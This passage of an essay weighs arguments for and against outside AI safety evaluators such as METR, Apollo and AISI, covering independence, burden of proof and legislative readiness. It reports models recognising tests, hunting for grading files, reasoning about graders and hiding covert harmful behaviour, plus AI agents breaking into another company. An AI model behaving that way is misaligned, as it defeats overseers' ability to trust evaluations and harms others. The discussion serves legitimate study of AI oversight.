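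Leicht illustrates the habit of ignoring results with an imagined debate in which sceptics point out that OpenAI's o1 model caused no harm despite evaluators' concerns. The events of 2026 only partly fit his argument. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after a worrying result, so its executives had not become indifferent to all results. But OpenAI relied mainly on its own tests, and its agents had recently broken into another company. A strong response to an outside evaluator's result, with no recent incident, would be better evidence against Leicht. His argument would gain support if officials started to dismiss new warnings because earlier models had proved harmless.

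### The ControlAI adviser's case

The ControlAI adviser, who believed that outside tests had never blocked or delayed a model, argues more broadly that evaluators depend on laws that do not exist, place the burden of proof on the wrong people and lack independence from the companies they test.

Apollo assumes that regulations would require both independent audits and action after concerning results. The adviser says that no such regulation exists, and that evaluators have drawn attention and resources away from the effort to pass it. People who replied pointed to laws in the European Union, California, New York, Texas and South Korea. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model shows that the adviser is wrong to say no such regulation exists, though the adviser is closer to the truth about regular independent audits.

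A better reply is that legislators find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. If evaluators have already developed the tests and trained the staff, a law mainly has to require developers to cooperate. The history of algorithmic audits supports this, since regulations there built on existing practice. One respondent went further and said that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting AI laws passed, but offered no evidence about any particular law. Drafting papers or a legislator's account could provide that evidence.

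The adviser's claim about diverted resources also needs evidence. As in the dispute over if-then commitments, nobody has shown what the same people and money would have achieved in politics. The claim would be stronger if donors said they had funded evaluations instead of a campaign for legislation, though the campaign might still have failed.

The objection about the burden of proof starts from expert disagreement. In 2023 leading researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The adviser concludes that companies should have to prove their research is safe before they continue. Evaluators instead accept that companies may continue until somebody shows a particular system is dangerous. AISI says its tests are not meant to designate any system as safe.

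But evaluators did not create this arrangement. Where no law forbids a product, a company may usually sell it, and people who want a law have to persuade legislators. One respondent compared AI to medicines in the United States, where companies could once sell drugs without proving anything about them. Legislators strengthened the rules in stages, and by 1962 the law required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe and effective before selling it.

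A rule that put the burden of proof on developers, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, would still need evaluations, because developers would rely on test results to make their case. For embedded evaluations, Apollo now proposes a voluntary version of this approach, in which the developer makes safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them.

The adviser's concern still has some force, since a system may look safer simply because outsiders have tested it. Apollo acknowledged in 2023 that developers might use audits to make poor safety work look adequate, do less safety work because they expected auditors to catch any problems, or use the auditors' involvement to defend themselves legally after an accident. Miranda Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, likewise warns that audits can become checkbox exercises that provide false confidence. One way to measure this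 harm would be to count how often developers cite outside tests when they oppose a law or defend themselves in court.

Evaluators are accused of lacking independence because developers decide when they get access and on what terms, and because many evaluators have worked for the companies they now test. METR's chief executive previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and when the adviser wrote, AISI's chief technology officer was a former head of OpenAI's governance team. The adviser accepts that a few such appointments can be useful, but worries that people with the same background will overlook the same problems, and that someone who may want a job at a developer will hesitate to criticise it.

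Defenders of METR's ties to the AI industry usually point out, correctly, that regulators need people who understand the industry. American financial regulators hire from Wall Street, and few people outside AI companies know how the most advanced models work. But a financial regulator can fine the banks its staff came from, and METR has no such power to offset its ties.

Evaluators can reduce the conflict without giving up experienced staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, disclosure of financial relationships, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they assess. Apollo bars employees from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest, and it refuses unrelated grants and investments from organisations whose systems it tests.

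How evaluators are paid remains a problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

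That principle could become awkward for Apollo, which planned to sell its monitoring tools first to leading companies that develop or use AI agents. Those customers could include the companies it evaluates. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of Apollo and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The mission director can object to a sale, but the other two directors can outvote them.

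The adviser exaggerates in calling evaluators subordinate to the companies, since METR has published criticism that Anthropic would presumably rather have avoided. But one evaluator's experience with one developer is limited evidence. If a developer cut off an evaluator after an unfavourable report, or an evaluator withdrew a finding to keep its access, the adviser's claim would be much harder to dispute.

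### Whether experts need the results

In early 2025 a new AI benchmark led to an online exchange about whom such tests are for. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, saw no safety benefit in the benchmark. She wrote that people had once hoped test results would shock legislators into action, but "there is no scientific result that will do the advocacy work for us". She thought findings had to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement. Findings alone were not enough, in her view, because most people knew too little about advanced AI, and law and society had too little experience of its risks.

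Jim Babcock replied that evaluations were not only for advocacy but also "for experts to use for situational awareness", meaning that experts need an accurate picture of what AI systems can do.

Elmore and Babcock could both be right, because she was writing about legislators and he about experts. Later events fit her view fairly well. AISI's Zero Energy result reached British organisations with specific advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which gave network managers much more to act on than a score alone would have.

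Babcock's defence depends on experts making better decisions because of the results. Safety researchers, for example, have to choose which problems to study, and another participant in the discussion thought tests could help show when AI systems could do some safety research themselves. Some evidence suggests that experts learn from evaluations. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was well above Ryan Greenblatt's forecast, and METR's time-horizon chart has influenced how researchers plan their work.

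It would count against this defence if experts kept the same forecasts and research plans after surprising results, or if the tests misled them. The second problem has begun to appear. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that signs of models recognising a test rose from 1–2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in experimental models. Some models looked for the files used to grade them and reasoned about what the grader wanted. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the models' covert harmful behaviour increased, so an ordinary test may make a model look better behaved than it is.

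Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that neither current capability evaluations nor auditing games strongly support claims by Anthropic and METR about how reliable their assessments are. In an auditing game, testers try to find a problem that colleagues have deliberately built into a model. These doubts affect reassuring results most, because a model may behave well only because it recognised the test. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test.

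Evaluators discovered much of this problem themselves, which gives the expert-awareness defence some support. But experts at AI companies learn from the same tests as safety researchers, and they may use them to make models more capable. Whether better awareness improves safety therefore depends on which experts act on it, and how.

### Whether the evidence will be ready

Another defence is that evaluators are preparing for a time when governments are more willing to act. An accident could make governments willing within days, while a good test can take months to build. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that oversight of many technologies began only after major disasters. It also argues that early norms about access and disclosure can shape what formal oversight can later require.

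Events in autumn 2026 partly tested this defence. Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's call to slow down, AI companies and the White House endorsed outside evaluation. METR and Apollo already had experienced staff and methods. On 30 September Apollo published an account of the testimony its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had given to the US Senate. He had warned that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse and had set out four steps to take before models learned to hide deception, so Apollo was ready to give legislators advice as well as evidence.

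However, this was followed by a voluntary accord, not a law that tied a test result to a response. Preparing for political will means preparing rules as well as measurements, and evaluators and their allies may have neglected the rules. The commenter on *Our current big stupid* thought few serious conversations were taking place about policy for a future with more concern and political will, because much of the field focused on what was politically acceptable at the time.

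Elmore's argument and the readiness defence partly concern where extra effort would help most. Suppose the invented test is worth 4.6, but only if a government is willing to act and the evidence is ready. If the chance of political will is 20 per cent and the chance of readiness is 80 per cent, and the two are independent, the expected value is 0.74. Raising the chance of political will by 10 percentage points would add 0.37, while raising the chance of readiness by 10 points would add only 0.09. If the two probabilities were reversed, raising readiness would add more. The comparison also depends on how much effort each improvement would take, which nobody knows.

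The readiness defence needs a time limit, because otherwise its supporters can always say the right moment has not arrived. They could name the next major AI bill in a particular country and predict which of their tests or thresholds it will use. The defence would lose much of its force if that country passed a strict law after an accident without drawing on any of their work. It would also be weaker if legislators asked how capable a model must be before the government should step in, and the evaluators had no answer.
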